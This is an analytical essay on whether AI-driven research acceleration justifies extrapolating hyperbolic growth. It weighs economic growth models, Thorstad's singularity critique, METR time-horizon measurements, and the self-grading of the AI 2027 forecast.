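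AI's share of the work is growing quickly, according to the laboratories' own figures. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI carried out with only high-level supervision rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

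These numbers measure activity rather than progress. Anthropic's engineers now merge about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024, but a longer program isn't necessarily better. OpenAI's figure shows how much more it spends on AI coding, which could mean the work is valuable, but it doesn't measure how much faster new models arrive. AI also still fails at some important tasks. For example, GPT-6 can't solve some debugging problems from OpenAI's research that take experienced people hours or days.

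Anthropic's 26% is the most informative of these figures because it covers 378 kinds of research task, weighted by the staff time they take. If AI did 26% of the tasks at no cost and didn't help with the rest, Tadepalli's formula gives a rough estimate that research output could be multiplied by at most 1.35 if every task is indispensable, or by at most 2.2 with his value of σ. Anthropic has published only the totals, so outsiders can't check how it rated each task.

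## What evidence would justify extrapolating such a curve to AI?

There is still little evidence that AI's feedback on AI research will become strong enough to sustain acceleration. How much more evidence a forecaster needs depends on how likely they thought hyperbolic growth was beforehand, and the debate about the burden of proof is mostly about that starting probability. Suppose a new finding is ten times as likely if AI progress will become hyperbolic as it is otherwise. A forecaster who started at 1% should move to 9%, and one who started at 20% should move to 71%.

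### Which past counts as normal?

Roodman uses long-run history to check forecasts of steady growth. He follows the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who recommended testing an "inside view", based on the details of a case, against an "outside view", based on how often similar things have happened. The details suggest that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less, because population growth is slowing and poorer countries will have less catching up to do. His outside view is the curve he fitted to world output since 10,000 BC, which gives a median singularity date of 2047. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest.

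But the outside view depends on how far back you look. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Coefficient Giving contrasts two extrapolations. The "standard story" extends the 2% annual growth in income per person that the richest economies have had for 150 years. The "explosive growth story" extends the acceleration of world output over 10,000 years, which would push growth above 30% a year before 2100. Davidson gives both some weight, but gives the standard story more for the near future because its data are newer and better.

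In the data Davidson uses, world growth first exceeded 0.03% a year in 5000 BC, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. If the third had been shorter by the same proportion, growth would have reached 30% by the middle of the 20th century. Davidson attributes its failure to do so to the demographic transition. He therefore doesn't trust the long-run models for the period since about 1880, unless AI systems can take the place of a growing population.

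Economists tend to favor the standard story. In the most comprehensive survey Davidson found, every expert thought it at least 90% likely that growth in income per person would average below 5% a year until 2100. However, the survey included growth rates only for the 20th century and had no question about explosive growth. The experts rated their own expertise in the subject at about 6 out of 10.

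The long record may also show a few jumps instead of continuous acceleration. Holden Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth*, on Cold Takes, argues that this would weaken the case for a future explosion but not remove it. Like the "ignorance" argument in Davidson's report, it holds that 150 years of steady growth would still be a poor reason to demand exceptional proof of another jump. That seems right, but a jump to faster exponential growth isn't hyperbolic growth, so this argument can't justify extrapolating a hyperbolic curve.

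### Steady growth needs an explanation too

Davidson and Roodman both object to treating exponential growth as a default that needs no justification, because theory explains accelerating growth more easily than growth at a constant rate. In the growth equation, growth is exponential only if r is exactly 1. Davidson cites a 2007 proof by the economist Jakub Growiec that a wide class of growth models produces exponential growth only under some exact condition of this kind, and there is often no reason why that condition should hold.

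Nearly steady growth for a century or two doesn't require a remarkable coincidence, because in practice r only has to be close to 1. If US growth had started at 2% a year with an r of 1.1, four doublings of income would have raised the growth rate to just 2.6%, and the singularity would have come 500 years after the start.

Davidson replies that we should still ask what kept economic growth so steady. He thinks there is about a 75% chance that it was growth in the number of people, and therefore of researchers, as in Charles Jones's model. Population growth is slowing, so if this explanation is right, economic growth should slow too, unless AI systems can replace researchers.

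A 2020 model by the economist Pietro Peretto avoids the exact condition. In it, research alone would speed up growth without limit, but new companies keep spreading the research more thinly, which holds growth steady. Davidson finds it implausible that the number of companies would have to grow faster than the population, and that banning new ones would make output infinite in a finite time. Still, the model shows that some unknown mechanism could be stabilising growth.

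Davidson asked whether economics gives a strong reason to dismiss forecasts of transformative AI this century, and found that it doesn't. He concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation is plausible too. Showing that explosive growth will happen would require much stronger evidence than showing that it can't be ruled out.

### The demand for extraordinary evidence

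In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad calls a sustained intelligence explosion an extraordinary claim, meaning one with a low probability before we look at the evidence. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18. Thorstad argues that we need strong positive reasons to believe in such growth, beyond a demonstration that it is physically possible.

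Thorstad particularly criticises extrapolating from a single moment. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent machines, citing the difference between what Alan Turing designed and what an average person could have designed. Even if the example is right, it comes from the start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Growth stays hyperbolic only if the same feedback holds over many further doublings. Thorstad cites world population as a warning, since its hyperbolic growth ended long before its critical time.

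Acceleration looks less extraordinary against Davidson's long record than against the last century. But the record does less to meet Thorstad's demand, because in the better data since 1500 any hyperbolic pattern in world output lasted fewer than seven doublings, while Bostrom's model requires ten doublings in a year and a half.

Thorstad also gives four reasons to expect growth to slow: ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold back the whole process, physical resources are limited, and better hardware produces less than proportional gains in intelligence. As an example of the first, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced over 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s.

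Progress can still accelerate when ideas get harder to find, as Thorstad's example of computer chips shows. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, while the productivity of chip research fell by a factor of 18, or about 13% per doubling. If those chips had run all the researchers, as in Solomonoff's toy model, each doubling would also have doubled the workforce, making progress about 75% faster. Duplicated work would weaken this effect but not reverse it.

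The calculation leaves out factories, materials and experiments, so bottlenecks are a more serious objection than ideas getting harder to find. To remove the bottlenecks, AI would have to improve or replace every slow part of the process, and no trend in AI research so far covers all of those parts.

Thorstad's argument about hardware has held up less well. He observes that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, and asks defenders of the singularity to name a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. The gains look linear partly because chess and Go ratings are logarithmic. METR's time horizon, published after his paper, may also be the kind of measure he asked for. But it has grown roughly exponentially, with a speed-up around 2024, which isn't yet the growth he doubts.

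*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* agrees with philosophical critics that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but considers it credible that AI could improve itself enough in a short time to affect safety.

### Explosive growth without a hyperbola

Thorstad sets aside weaker claims about the economy, which he says merit serious consideration. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examine one such claim, that AI could make the world economy grow by more than 30% a year. Only the first of their three arguments leads to hyperbolic growth.

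It starts from a simplified economy in which AI can do all the work that people do:

output = A × K^b

Here A is productivity, which research improves, and K is everything that investment can buy, including machines and AI workers. If b is 1, twice as many factories and AI workers produce twice as much. Growth is hyperbolic if b plus the returns to research exceeds 1. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of 0.32 for the returns in the US economy, so b only has to exceed 0.68, which means that doubling K has to raise output by more than 60%.

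The usual objection is that some inputs can't be bought in unlimited quantities, such as land, energy or work that customers want humans to do. In this model, such inputs reduce b. If they account for 40% of production, b is 0.6 and growth doesn't accelerate. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that critics rarely calculate how much growth their bottleneck would still allow. That is a reasonable request, but their condition also depends on b, and nobody can measure b for an economy in which AI does all the work.

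The second argument needs no research. Suppose technology stands still and the economy invests in AI workers and other capital. With their assumptions, growth can exceed 30% a year if

cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that is invested. They estimate the cost at $15,000, from the price of computing and a rough figure for how much computation a human brain does. The economy would then have to invest about 20% of its output, which is a normal rate. If an AI worker cost four times as much, it would have to invest 53%. The result is exponential growth with a doubling time of under three years, and no singularity.

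Third, automating a large share of work within a few years could cause a temporary surge. If output rose tenfold in under nine years, it would grow by 30% a year on average, even if growth stopped afterwards.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine counterarguments and find none decisive. Regulation could prevent explosive growth, but they think it would require lasting coordination between countries despite the falling cost of building AI and strong incentives to build it. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. By their account, Davidson tentatively put them at 30%, assuming sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

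They warn against putting much confidence in their figure, because it relies on economic models applied far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them. These probabilities also can't be compared with Thorstad's scepticism about a hyperbola in intelligence. An economy that grew by 30% a year for decades would confirm their forecast without answering his doubts.

### Is economic history a fair comparison for AI?

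New ideas once led to more people, who produced more ideas, until the demographic transition broke this feedback loop. AI could restore it if better ideas raise revenue, which pays for more computing power, which runs more AI researchers.

Growth in the richest economies stopped accelerating around the time that higher incomes stopped producing more people, which is some evidence of what happens when a link in the feedback loop breaks. Erdil and Besiroglu count this in favour of the theory behind their first argument. But economists built the theory knowing that growth had levelled off, and a single transition around the Industrial Revolution could explain the same pattern. We will be able to test the theory on new evidence by watching whether growth accelerates as AI closes the loop again.

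Much else about long-run human growth doesn't carry over to AI. A person takes about two decades to grow up and can then do every kind of work in the loop, from farming to inventing to raising the next generation. Developers can copy an AI system as soon as they have the chips to run it, but AI does only part of the research, and people still build the power stations and chip factories. We can't learn from the long-run record what happens when AI does only some of the work in the loop.

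People in 1500 were probably about as capable as people in 1000, so the feedback loop increased their number and knowledge but not their ability. AI systems themselves become more capable, which could make the feedback stronger than it ever was with people.

Any hyperbolic growth in AI could also end for different reasons. Human population growth slowed because parents chose to have fewer children as they became richer. AI companies have no such reason to build fewer systems, but they could run out of money, electricity or data, or governments could make them slow down.

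For these reasons, neither the exponent nor the critical time of a curve fitted to world output can be transferred to AI. Roodman's r of 1.55 reflects how people farmed, traded and invented, and the year 2047 depends on the size of the world economy. It is reasonable to use history to raise the starting probability that AI progress would accelerate if AI took over the whole loop, but evidence that it is accelerating has to come from data on AI.

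### When could measurements decide?

Suppose one measure of AI capability doubles every four months. On a second curve, the first doubling also takes four months, but each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. This is a hyperbola with an r of about 1.15, and it becomes infinite after 40 months. Both start at 1:

| Month | Exponential | Hyperbola | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 1.03 |
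| 12 | 8 | 10.4 | 1.3 |
| 18 | 23 | 51 | 2.3 |
| 24 | 64 | 415 | 6.5 |
| 30 | 181 | about 9,100 | 50 |

METR's uncertainty range for Claude Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, a factor of about 6.5. With a single measurement this uncertain, the gap between the curves takes about two years to become as wide as the range.

Averaging the measurements of several models would help. If their errors were independent, averaging four models would narrow the range to a factor of 2.5. Six models would be enough to separate the curves by month 18, but separating them by month 12 would take about 49. Some errors wouldn't average out. For example, if METR misjudged how long its hardest tasks take people, the estimates for all the newest models would be off in the same way.

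The comparison also assumes that the forecaster fixes the exponential's doubling time in advance. A forecaster who refits it after 24 months can choose a doubling time of about 2.8 months and stay within 41% of the hyperbola for the whole period. The mistake would show up only in new data, with the refitted exponential too low by a factor of about seven after six more months. Forecasters on both sides should therefore publish their curves, including a version with a single break, before the data arrive.

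They will also need harder tests, because METR's current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons beyond 16 hours. A time horizon that starts at 16 hours reaches 128 hours after a year on the exponential and about 167 on the hyperbola.

Measuring whether AI speeds up its own development could give an answer sooner. If progress speeds up while staff and computing power keep growing at their old rates, AI's help is a likely cause. If each gain in capability then shortens the time to the next over several generations of models, there is a reason to extrapolate that doesn't depend on the shape of one curve.

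### AI 2027 as a live test

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, with concrete predictions that led from better coding tools to superintelligence by the end of 2027. It has since graded its own scenario, beginning with AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). Overall, measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. Some of the results were:

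| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The time horizon grew 4% faster than a typical curve from the project's forecasting model, but 34% slower than the curve in the project's published graph, which contained an error.

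The overall grade depends on how the predictions are combined. Averaging all 15 gives 75%, but seven concern computing power, so the graders averaged by category. The score for how much AI speeds up software research was especially low. One grader explained in a comment at Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the starting level, and less because growth since then had been slow.

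The forecast based on this grade stretches the timeline of *AI 2027*. The scenario's rapid acceleration begins 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, reaching that point would take 32 months, so the acceleration would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The method assumes the point in dispute, that progress will follow the same curve, only later. Most of the acceleration in *AI 2027* comes in 2027, so a good grade for 2025 is weak evidence that it will happen.

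Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, later raised the grade, putting the pace at 70% to 90% in August. Part of the increase may come from a change in method, because the AI Futures Project had dropped some old predictions from the count, including incorrect ones about coding scores. It also moved away from relying on the time horizon alone, because people disagree so much about whether that trend should be super-exponential.

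On 5 November, METR published a report on Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that its AI was improving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, as measured by well-specified tests. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues add in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and that it guessed AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if so, AI's contribution is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They now expect an AI that could replace a company's entire research staff to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

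A forecast needs this kind of evidence about the mechanism, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted the most important data, which it said could help competitors. The doubled pace could also come from either hyperbolic growth or a one-off improvement in research tools. On the example curve, the growth rate doubles after capability has doubled 6.6 times. To support hyperbolic growth, later reports would have to show the pace rising further.

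Data from other companies, however, suggest slower progress. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the forecasts with the length of real research tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. The length of tasks that AI completed at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implied. Both findings could be correct, since AI may be improving quickly at well-specified tests but slowly at messier work. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic because the company hasn't released enough detail.

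The project's forecasts have also changed a lot in a short time. In December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. By April, Kokotajlo's median date had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Updating on new evidence is sensible, but changes this large show how weakly the data constrain the date.

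In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance that an AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027 at less than 50%, and points out that small differences in acceleration can move such dates dramatically. In the example above, if each doubling took 5% less time than the last instead of 10%, the critical time would be 80 months away instead of 40. Yet after a year, the two hyperbolas would differ by only about 16%.
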